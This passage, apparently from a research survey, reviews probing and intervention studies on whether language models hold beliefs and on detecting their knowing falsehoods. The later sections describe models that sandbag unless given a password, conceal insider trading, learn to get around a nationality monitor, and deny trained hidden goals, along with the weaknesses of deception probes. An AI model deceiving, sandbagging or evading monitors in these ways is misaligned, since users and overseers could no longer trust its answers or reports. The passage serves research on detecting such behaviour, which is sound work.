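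Chalmers acknowledges that current methods are a long way from this. A standard probe tests a proposition chosen in advance, must be trained on examples with known answers, and detects belief-like states but not goals. He cites one partial advance from 2024, in which Feng and colleagues trained probes to detect names and countries, and another to detect which name went with which country. They could then read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" without training a probe for each.

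Even if a probe could read every proposition, we would still need to label the system's attitude to each one in the log. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal methods are too fragile to do this alone. Their main example is acceptance, the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptances affect what a system does, occur across subjects and more or less fit together, so they could pass most of the tests for belief. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant across contexts, whereas acceptances shift with the practical stakes. A probe trained to sort true statements from false ones in one setting cannot detect that difference.

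Friedman and Duede would first study a model's behaviour by varying its instructions, prompts, tools and conversation history, and only then look inside it for an explanation. They borrow an example from neuroscience. Researchers had studied weakly electric fish by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They later watched the fish catch prey and realised that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied signals like these, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

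This is a good argument for varying the context, but a weaker one against internal methods, because researchers can read activations in every context they create. They could make the consequences of a wrong answer worse while holding the evidence fixed, and check whether the truth signal moved. Friedman and Duede say that designing data for such a test would be a research task in itself, which seems right, but the test is still possible in principle. Chalmers's proposal can also accommodate much of the criticism. A thought log uses inputs and outputs as evidence, and he thinks that what a state represents depends on both what it correlates with and what it causes. If some states turned out to be acceptances, the log could list them as such. Friedman and Duede also allow that internal work may produce important results, so much of the dispute is about where research should begin.

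### Inferring a belief from answers alone

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well an observer can predict a model's behavior by attributing a belief to it, without examining its internals. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged from medical and demographic data whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which one player has a secret role, and judged whether a given player was the werewolf. In the third, it judged which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

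Smolin and Wilder gave the model 16 separate requests for each case. Three asked how likely the event was, once as a number and twice on five-step scales. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to vote a player out. Twelve of these came in matched sets. A model that decides only by expected result should make the same choice whether it is told to act whenever the probability exceeds one third, told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gains two points or loses one.

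Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability *P* of a yes follows

log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = α + β log[*z*/(1 − *z*)]

The values of α and β differ between requests but stay the same across cases, and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Suppose β is 4 and α is 4 log 2. The model answers yes half the time when *z* is 1/3, about 94% of the time when *z* is 1/2, and about 6% of the time when *z* is 1/5. A larger β would make the change from no to yes sharper. If a model's responses were inconsistent with one another, no choice of *z* would predict them well.

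On cases they had not used for fitting, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from the three likelihood reports to predict the decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the reports. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to responses with more than two possible values. Predictions for highly capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, predictions also remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the decision rule on two domains and applied it to the third.

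Weaker models often acted only at higher confidence when the choice was framed as a bet. They were still more likely to act when *z* was higher. Smolin and Wilder take this to suggest that these models have degrees of belief but convert them into action inconsistently. In the strongest models, such framing effects largely disappeared, and a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

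An interpretationist can take this as good evidence that capable models have beliefs, at least about one-off decisions with two possible states of the world. It also gives interpretability researchers something to look for, since a quantity that organises so many responses presumably has some basis in the activations. But the test is undemanding, since a simple kidney-disease calculator that computed a risk score and compared it with each threshold would pass. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

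For questions about motive, the larger gap is that the method doesn't establish whether the model's responses are sincere. Suppose a model represented a player as the werewolf but protected him in all 16 responses. The inferred *z* would be low and the predictions would be excellent, but the method would have measured a belief the model was feigning. The experiment gave the models no reason to do this. In the Sydney case, the user's opinion may pull the answer away from what the model represents as true, so an observer would at least need to compare requests with and without that pressure, and probably examine the model's internal representations too.

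### Whose belief is it?

A belief might belong to the trained model, to the model in one particular conversation, or to the persona it has adopted. To compare the first two possibilities, Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. Roughly half the variation in the answers for a given case came from which passage the model had written. Answers given after one passage still helped to predict answers given after another, though usually less well than answers given after the same passage did.

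The weights supply a starting point shared across conversations, but a conversation can move the belief away from it. A truth reading taken under a neutral question therefore shows only how the model represented the claim in that context. To explain sycophantic agreement, a researcher also needs a reading from the conversation in which the model agreed, since the user's words or the model's own reasoning may have changed the belief.

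*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* studies models speaking as 15 historical characters, including Darwin. The experimenters compared the truth probe's scores on falsehoods that people in the character's era believed, such as the claim that light waves travel through a "luminiferous aether", with its scores on matched-topic falsehoods that those people would have rejected. If role-play merely made a model more tolerant of falsehoods, the scores would rise equally for both. A larger rise for the era's own beliefs would suggest that the model was adopting some of the character's outlook.

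The experimenters gave some models a persona using only a prompt, and further trained others on 300 question-and-answer examples written in character. Others went through Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written account of the character's worldview and on self-descriptions in the character's voice. For comparison, the experimenters included models with "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, here harmful medical advice, leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects.

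They scaled the probe readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also started the model off with a false claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama-3.3-70B were as follows.

| Training | Shift toward true on the probe | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
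|---|---|---|---|
| 300 examples in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The bottom row is only roughly comparable with the others, because the misaligned models and the historical characters were tested on different claims. For the misaligned models, the probe figure covers statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the behavioural figures cover a wider range of falsehoods.

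Prompting and training on examples favoured the era's beliefs over the matched falsehoods for all 15 characters, but the effect was small. The models trained on examples defended statements that were both true and accepted in the character's era 65% of the time, but defended the era's false beliefs only 14% of the time. They often backed down while staying in character. In ordinary role-play, then, the probe mostly reads the trained model's view, and the character's opinions are closer to lines in a script. If a model playing a confused tourist agrees that Sydney is the capital, a reading of "false" does not show that the tourist is lying, since the character may not share what the model registers. Similarly, a persona may not know of a hidden goal that training has given the model.

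Open Character Training is harder to classify, and the two theories of belief give different results. Judged by its conduct, the trained Darwin believes in the aether about as firmly as the misaligned models believe their falsehoods. But its probe shift is less than half as large as theirs, so a representationalist would be more hesitant to call this a belief. The measurement is also less secure, because the training rotated the truth direction well away from its original position and the experimenters had to fit new probes. With the new probes, modern truths that the character's era rejected moved toward false, but the original probe did not confirm this. The model did, as expected, deny modern truths more often, by 37.5 percentage points.

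Probe scores and behavior also agreed only loosely for individual statements. The models trained on examples stood by about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below the probe's average, and 27% of claims that scored one standard deviation above it. This suggests that the probe measures something related to commitment, but the models still abandoned most claims with fairly high scores.

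## Testing whether the output depends on the truth signal

In the role-play experiments, models were more likely to stand by claims that scored higher on the truth probe. Only an intervention on the signal could show whether it helped produce those answers.

### Decodable but idle

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the user's claim is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 1 if the user believes the claim and −1 if the user doubts it. The later layers use only the second coordinate, and the model agrees with the claim whenever that coordinate is positive. A probe could read the first coordinate perfectly, but the model's output would not depend on it. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the activation is (−1, 1) and the model agrees. It would still agree if an experimenter changed the −1 to 1. A real model might contain a truth signal that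 its later layers don't use for a given prompt, because an earlier layer used it or because it is useful for other prompts.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, uses the grammatical information that can be read from its activations. They fitted a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from the activations, removed the directions the classifier used, and fitted a new classifier to what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to the final part of BERT, which predicts the hidden word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

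BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. The table gives its accuracy afterwards for four of the six properties.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
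| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes detected phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing the boundary information did not harm word prediction. Across all six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the property mattered for predicting words.

Whether a signal is idle depends on the task and the layer. In this test BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its task was mostly to reproduce that word. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random removal. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in its earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one.

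### What each intervention can show

Researchers have mainly used steering, erasure and interchange to test truth signals, and each can establish something different. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied all three to the signal that separates correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

Steering can show whether changing the signal changes the output. In Qwen2-7B, steering along the probe's direction toward "correct" lowered the error rate from 56% to 52%, and steering the other way raised it to 61%. The total difference was 9.1 percentage points, compared with less than one point for random directions. Six models showed effects of 2.8 to 10 points. The direction therefore influences the answers, though even the strongest steering left Qwen wrong on more than half the questions.

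Erasure tests whether the signal is necessary for the output. If it is, removing the signal should change the output. Cho and colleagues removed the correctness direction from five models and found that a classifier could no longer tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They conclude that the direction is "necessary", but they showed only that it is necessary for detection. The experiment confirms that the erasure worked, but it doesn't show that the models needed the direction to answer, because they measured the classifier's performance and not the models' answers.

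Neither method shows how many dimensions the mechanism occupies. Removing one direction is enough to defeat every linear classifier for a yes-or-no property, even if the model spreads that property over eight dimensions. Interchange can address this. The experimenter chooses a subspace with *k* dimensions and replaces an activation's component in that subspace with the component from another example:

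*h*′ = *h*₁ − *Ph*₁ + *Ph*₂

Here *h*₁ might come from an incorrect answer and *h*₂ from a correct one, and *P* projects onto the subspace. A training procedure searches for the subspace in which the swap most reliably flips the predicted correctness. Cho and colleagues tried subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions in five models and got the best results with one to five. They treat five as an upper limit for those models at the layer they tested. This experiment also measured predicted correctness instead of the models' own answers, so only the steering result is direct evidence about what the models say.

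### What the probe reads and what moves the answer

Even when a truth direction affects the output, much of what a probe reads along it may have no effect. In the preprint *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed the general truth direction that Bürger and colleagues had proposed, using the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B. The prompts gave the model factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 under these instructions.

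To break the direction into parts, Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. The dictionary here had 16,384 features, each with its own direction *d*ᵢ. If *f*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is active, then

*h* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ, and so *w* · *h* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ (*w* · *d*ᵢ)

A feature can therefore contribute a lot to the probe's score *w* · *h* if its direction lines up with *w*. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by this alignment, and also by how much a small change in each one would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the 100 features best aligned with the probe were not among the 100 that would shift the model's preference most.

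They then removed features by subtracting *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ from the activation and counted how many answers flipped. "Shared" features were near the top of both rankings, and "probe-only" features were near the top of only the probe's ranking.

| Test | Shared | Probe-only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 13% to 27% | 6% | 1% |
| Average of five repetitions | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Features chosen on one half of the statements, tested on the other | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

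In the main experiment, removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips didn't come from garbled output. Removing the probe-only features moved the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared ones, so a researcher watching only the probe would have judged the wrong features important. However, the difference between shared and probe-only features is much smaller in the most careful of the three tests, shown in the last row of the table.

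The output still depends on the truth direction, since removing the whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. Removing another set of 16 features, chosen for both how strongly they were active and how closely they aligned with the probe, flipped 17.6%. A feature can point exactly along the probe's direction and still have little effect if it is rarely active, so the probe's weights are not a reliable guide to what the model uses.

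The direction of the flips is harder to reconcile with a belief about the statement. In a run with 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The imbalance is partly due to the model having answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, which left few "False" answers to flip. Even so, 12% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with only 4% of the "False" ones.

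Tiwari and colleagues explain that the features carry evidence for "True", so removing them makes the model more likely to answer "False". But the prompts had told the model to lie. If it had been using the signal to work out which answer was the lie, weakening the evidence that a statement was true should have made it more likely to answer "True". The features seem instead to support the answer "True" whatever the instructions. The experiment is also a poor test of lying, because a model that knew the facts and followed the instructions would almost never have answered correctly, and this one did so 40% of the time. It also covers only one layer and one sparse autoencoder.

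### Removing a falsehood from Minerva-7B

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) compared a truth probe with a more direct way of changing what a model says. The study tested Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English text, on 25 falsehoods in five framings. The model went wrong on between one and four of the 25 facts when the prompt contained an assertion of the falsehood followed by a request for the truth. It went wrong on 18 when the prompt was a question about something else that presupposed the falsehood, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?"

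Davide and Collovà read the model's middle and late layers with a "Jacobian lens", which converts an activation into scores for the words the model is disposed to say. In 25 of the 29 wrong answers across all framings, the true name was among the ten highest-scoring words in at least one of layers 19 to 29, even though the model went along with the false name. They describe the truth in these 25 cases as "suppressed".

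They then removed the direction of the false name from those layers and let the model answer again. Two people judged the answers without knowing which direction had been removed. Removing the false name's direction corrected 11 of the 25 answers and made 3 worse. Removing a random direction corrected none. Removing the true name's direction altered 12 answers and also corrected none, so the corrections weren't simply a result of disturbing the model.

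For comparison, Davide and Collovà trained a linear probe on 640 other prompts to tell whether the premise was true. The probe reached 77% accuracy at layer 10. Removing the probe's direction restored none of the 25 suppressed truths and changed only three answers. They conclude that a probe can decode a signal that doesn't control what the model says.

The conclusion is plausible, but this comparison supports it only weakly. The experiment removed the probe's direction only in layers 19 to 29, where the probe was right about 61% of the time, and not at layer 10, where it worked best. A poor probe in the later layers may have missed a truth signal that the model was using. The experiment also tested whether removing the signal would restore truthful output, and there is little reason to expect that. If the model registered "London is the capital of France" as false and this influenced its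 output, it presumably helped the model to object, so removing the signal would make an objection less likely. A better test would be to remove the signal when the model already corrects the user and see whether it stops.

The successful intervention also seems to act on words more than on beliefs. Davide and Collovà ran it in reverse on 116 prompts that the model answered correctly, removing the direction for the correct name. The name disappeared from 99 answers, but the sentences around it often remained. In one answer, the Mona Lisa was painted by "an Italian artist named Italian painter". The model apparently still had information about the artist but could not produce his name. Removing "London" may likewise correct an answer by suppressing the wrong word the model would otherwise produce, without changing what the model represents as true.

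### An agent that walks into walls

Language models can also act as agents, choosing a series of actions in an environment. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The best move is always known in this setting, so they could ask whether bad moves came from bad information.

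The model's actions often did not match the information it represented internally. Before the model wrote any reasoning, probes identified whether it had the key and whether the door was open with 100% accuracy on situations excluded from the probes' training. They also placed the model within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then chose to walk into it.

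To measure how far an action departs from the decoded belief, they first estimated from the model's choices how much it valued being in each situation. The belief-action gap is then the expected value of the best available action minus that of the action the model took. Suppose the probes assign 80% probability to a position where moving left reaches the key and 20% to one where moving right does, and reaching the key is worth 1. Moving left has an expected value of 0.8 and moving right 0.2, so a model that moves right has a gap of 0.6.

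Writing out its reasoning reduced the model's average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, meaning that its moves fitted the decoded information better, even though the probes' estimates of its position became less precise. The gap figures are rather uncertain, because the estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning, compared with about 25% for picking among the four directions at random. They predicted 45% afterwards.

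Okcu and colleagues changed the model's choice far more often by adding a sentence than by editing activations. When the added sentence said that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had put less than 70% on its first choice, and switched in 62.5% of cases if it had put 95% or more on it. Steering activations toward a chosen action produced that action 3.6% of the time, no better than steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision redirected the move in 20.8% of cases.

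The activation edits targeted the model's choice of action, at a place where a probe could read how settled that choice was. They did not change the model's information about the key, the door or its own position, so the experiment never directly tested whether that information caused the moves. Okcu and colleagues also say the failure shows only that these particular edits gave little control, not that the model ignores what the probes found.

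### How interventions mislead

A model may use a signal it doesn't need, as in Amelie's case. Suppose it stores whether a claim is false in two places, *s*₁ and *s*₂, each with the value 1 if the claim is false and −1 if it is true. The model corrects the user when *s*₁ + *s*₂ is positive. If an experimenter sets only *s*₁ to zero, the sum keeps its sign and every answer stays the same. The same happens if the experimenter sets only *s*₂ to zero. The experimenter might conclude that neither signal matters, although together they determine the answer.

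Removing the information everywhere, the obvious remedy, does more damage to everything else. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions before linear classifiers could no longer detect a word's grammatical role in its sentence. Word-prediction accuracy then fell from 94% to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the damage had little to do with grammatical role. They then gave the correct grammatical role back to the model and retrained the final step, which should have restored the original accuracy if they had removed only that property. Accuracy recovered to only 73.8%, so they had removed other information too.

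An intervention can also create activations that the model never produces on its own. Suppose activations along the truth direction are about 14 for true claims and 10 for false ones. Removing the direction sets them to 0, far outside the normal range, and the later layers' response may reveal little about how they treat true or false claims. Setting them to the average of 12 is a smaller change, but few real claims may have that value either. Interchange has an advantage because it combines parts of activations the model did produce, though the model may never produce that combination on its own.

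Steering can fail because the push was badly chosen. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguished paper gains and losses from settled ones, a difference known to affect how people gamble. Steering along it left the model's median bet unchanged. This is weak evidence that the model didn't use the distinction when betting, because steering also barely affected its judgment of whether an outcome was settled. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly, steering toward "settled" raised that answer only from 14% to 20% of cases, and accuracy was close to chance throughout. Many answers also broke the required format, which made the betting results harder to interpret.

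A positive result is usually easier to interpret than a null one. If a small, targeted change to a signal reliably alters the answer and a random change of the same size does not, the output almost certainly depends on something in that direction. It may still be unclear whether the model normally uses it that way, and whether the part that affects the answer is about truth.

### From a cause to a reason

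Even a clear causal effect would not show that the truth signal gave the model a reason, since the effect might be accidental, like the loosening of the climber's grip. For example, registering a claim as false might make a model's answers longer because of some quirk of training. Removing the signal would then shorten the answers, even though the signal had given the model no reason to write longer ones.

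A reason is distinctive because its effect depends on what it is about and on what the agent is trying to do. To test for the second condition, an experimenter could push the truth signal toward "true" and see how the answer changes as the task changes. The table compares a signal that works as information about the claim with one that merely favours the word "True".

| Task | Information about the claim | Bias toward the word "True" |
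|---|---|---|
| Say whether the claim is true | More "True" answers | More "True" answers |
| Answer "True" or "False" incorrectly | More "False" answers | More "True" answers |
| Answer A if the claim is true and B if it is false | More A answers | Little change |

The ordinary task in the top row cannot distinguish the two. When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to lie, removing features led to more "False" answers. That looks more like the right-hand column, but it is uncertain because the model lied poorly. The task in the last row avoids the words "True" and "False", and Jayabahu's game similarly changed the meanings of its two answer letters on every trial. A signal that passed in all three tasks would be influencing the output through what it represents.

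A signal of that sort might count as an epistemic reason, which is a reason to believe something, as black clouds are a reason to believe that it will rain. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, propose a way to calculate how strongly a single neuron "speaks for" a proposition. They begin with a set of possible situations and a probability for each. If the neuron's activation in situation *k* is *x*ₖ, they multiply that situation's probability by *e* to the power *x*ₖ and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The strength of the reason is

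½ log(odds of the proposition afterwards / odds before)

Suppose the Sydney claim is equally likely to be true or false, and a neuron has activation 1 when the claim is false and −1 when it is true. The odds that the claim is false rise from 1 to *e*², or about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. The neuron is evidence that the claim is false, with a strength of ½ log *e*² = 1.

This calculation needs only the neuron's activations and the correct labels, so a neuron with no effect on the rest of the network could get the same score as one that controlled the answer. Hornischer and Leitgeb therefore also run interventions. In a small Qwen model that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, they found the five neurons in the last layer whose scores most strongly favoured "positive" and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. They also set the five whose scores counted most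 strongly against "positive" to their average values. Together, these changes flipped 97.9% of the correct "positive" labels. This suggests that the scores had identified neurons that could affect the model's output, although the push was large enough to raise the worry about unnatural activations.

Hornischer and Leitgeb set aside reasons for action, which include operative reasons for saying something. A neuron that supports the proposition that Sydney is not the capital is a reason to believe it. Whether it is also a reason to tell the user so depends on the model's goal. Removing the truth signal could change the answers of both an honest model and a deceptive one.

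## What lie-detection probes show about knowing falsehoods

A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may simply be mistaken. If it represents the claim as false but asserts it anyway, it has knowingly stated a falsehood. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to accomplish some outcome. This requires an aim but not a false statement. For example, a model asked for the capital could reply that Sydney is Australia's largest and best-known city and let the user draw the wrong conclusion.

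A probe that detects what a model represents as true could help separate errors from knowing falsehoods. Some researchers have also tried to detect the aim behind such falsehoods.

### An early deception probe

According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built the probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) by prompting a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. They then gave the model the same factual statement as its response in both cases, for example one about the blue whale. They dropped the last few tokens, where it becomes clear whether the statement is true, and fitted a logistic regression to predict from the remaining activations which prompt the model had received. Since the statements were identical, they hoped the remaining difference would be an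 intention to deceive.

The probe scored AUROCs above 0.96 in several more realistic settings, including one where a model playing a trading assistant acts on an insider tip and conceals this from its manager. In the best-known result, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026, *Did you lie?*) could reproduce this only by repeating an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe judges a response by its average score across tokens, but the code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens pooled from many responses. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold using the averages, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses in a role-playing dataset, down from 96%.

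The probe also raises false alarms on honest answers and on fiction. One reason may be that its training labels record which instruction the model received, so the probe could learn to detect the instruction, or obedience to it, instead of an intention. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with answers that were either true or obedient, but not both. They asked a model for the sum of 7 and 6 and told it to answer in square brackets, then supplied the correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. On questions like this, their copy of the probe had an AUROC of 0.170, so it usually rated the wrong answer as more honest. All but one of the earlier probes they tested scored below chance. A new probe, whose training data included cases where the instructions demanded a false answer, scored 1.000. A probe can therefore be trained not to confuse truth with obedience, at least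 in this form.

### Reflex, role-play and changed beliefs

To check whether a probe detects strategic deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as strategic. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have such examples, for three reasons.

Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators passively, because of how its body looks. An opossum plays dead when threatened, and a dog may learn to whine as if it needed the toilet because whining gets it into the garden. These are conditioned responses. At the most complex level, a poker player bluffs because of the effect she expects to have on her opponent's beliefs, and only this level counts as strategic.

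We can sometimes tell the levels apart by changing what the target believes. If the owner is plainly sceptical and the dog keeps whining, it has probably just learned that whining works. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that raises the same question. It summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decides on them. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It might have been planning to get around the monitor, or simply have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they say that only further experiments could settle the question.

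The model may also be playing a part. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, includes a prompt in which the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility beneath the White House and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described itself snapping to attention, then assured him that the facility was secure. The benchmark would label this dishonest, but the model may be writing a character who lies, as a novelist does without lying to her readers. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the author of such a prompt probably had, it very often guessed an AI researcher. The insider-trading test has the same ambiguity, because the model is told to act as a trading bot called Alpha.

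The remaining problem is that a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. It was then very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise under ordinary questioning. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. After the MASK prompts, Gemini almost always called itself Gemini again when told to stop role-playing. This suggests that Gemini took the plain statement about its identity as information, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but sincere. Further questioning cannot always show whether a model is sincere, because a model keeping up a lie would answer in much the same way.

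### Giving up on intent

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by trying to detect knowing falsehoods without trying to identify the aim behind them. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a study from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They call a statement a lie if the model that generated it believes it to be false, whatever the model's reason for saying it.

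Wang and colleagues still had to establish what the model believed. This was hardest when they trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to do mathematics like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, because without the password the model might not have realised that its answers were wrong. They therefore showed it its own solutions, still without the password, and asked whether they contained false statements. Its judgments had an AUROC of 0.87. In another check, the model conceded errors in 77% of its wrong solutions, but also in 40% of its correct ones. Wang and colleagues call the evidence that the model knew its answers were wrong "significant" but not definitive, which seems fair.

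Across five settings, asking a model to classify its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Asking a version further trained to be honest raised this to 0.88. Truth probes did worse than these simple methods.

### When the transcript cannot reveal the lie

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, has the strongest results so far for probes designed to detect knowing falsehoods. The study counts a response as containing a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model, in that context, believes to be false, even if the statement is actually true.

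*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) accepts three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The first is clear evidence in the conversation. For example, if a flight-status tool has just reported that a flight is cancelled and the model tells the user it is on time, anyone reading the transcript can see the falsehood. The second is that the model says the opposite when researchers remove any pressure from the prompt and change as little else as possible. The third is that the model could not have done well in training without absorbing the claim. Falsehoods identified by the second or third kind of evidence often cannot be recognised from the transcript, and earlier detectors have tended to fail on them, according to the paper.

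The second kind of evidence does not fully rule out the possibility that the system's beliefs changed. A user's confident claim about Sydney is evidence about the answer as well as pressure to agree, so removing the claim removes both.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts, chosen so that the text alone showed whether the model was stating a falsehood. The probed models had written almost none of these transcripts. To score a response, the researchers usually add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", answer it once with "Yes." and once with "No.", and take the difference between the probe's two scores. This cancels anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally. Their most elaborate probe is a small neural network that takes input from six layers of the model and every token of the last exchange.

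They then tested the probes on falsehoods that the transcript could not reveal. In one test, they took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, and added a hint in favour of another answer. The model sometimes switched to that answer without mentioning the hint in its response. The probe could tell these answers from honest ones almost perfectly on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. But the hint was an answer key, so the model may well have come to believe the new answer. They also asked the model, in the follow-up question, whether it would have given the same answer without the key. The probe may therefore have detected the influence of the key rather than disbelief in the answer.

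Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), on which models developed in China often make false statements. All the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. This result is more interesting because nobody had instructed the models to lie. However, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged which answers were false, and the researchers kept only those it rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful. We still have to infer that the models disbelieved their false answers, and the truthful answers they also gave only partly support that inference.

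### The same denial from two models

The most telling test uses model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known trait. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight, all adapted from Qwen3.6-27B. Each has a hidden goal or habit and denies it when asked.

Cooney and colleagues made seven model organisms and looked for evidence that the models really held the beliefs they denied. One, for example, denies knowing the user's gender but secretly takes the user to be a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. On new questions where gender mattered only indirectly, the Qwen3.6 versions of this organism and its male counterpart acted on the hidden belief in 78% of cases. This is better evidence of a belief than the denial alone, since a model could learn to deny something by rote.

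Hollinsworth and colleagues built the eighth model organism. When an enterprise customer asks about GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, it steers the customer toward renting them from a fictional company called Bird Labs. In one comparison, this model and another organism both deny having that goal, but only the first is lying. The researchers removed each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because it would have revealed the lie. The remaining transcripts have the same structure, so a reader could only guess which denial was the lie. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, and at one threshold it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

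The two models have different weights, so the probe could be detecting a difference between them that is unrelated to lying. The main test avoids this by comparing each organism's denials of its own goal with the same organism's honest denials of goals it doesn't have. The last two columns of the results table show the share of lies caught at a threshold that flags no more than 2% of the organism's honest denials.

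| What the organism secretly does | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught by self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Deflects requests that would harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers' work uncritically | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations about AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
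| Presents itself favourably against rivals | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
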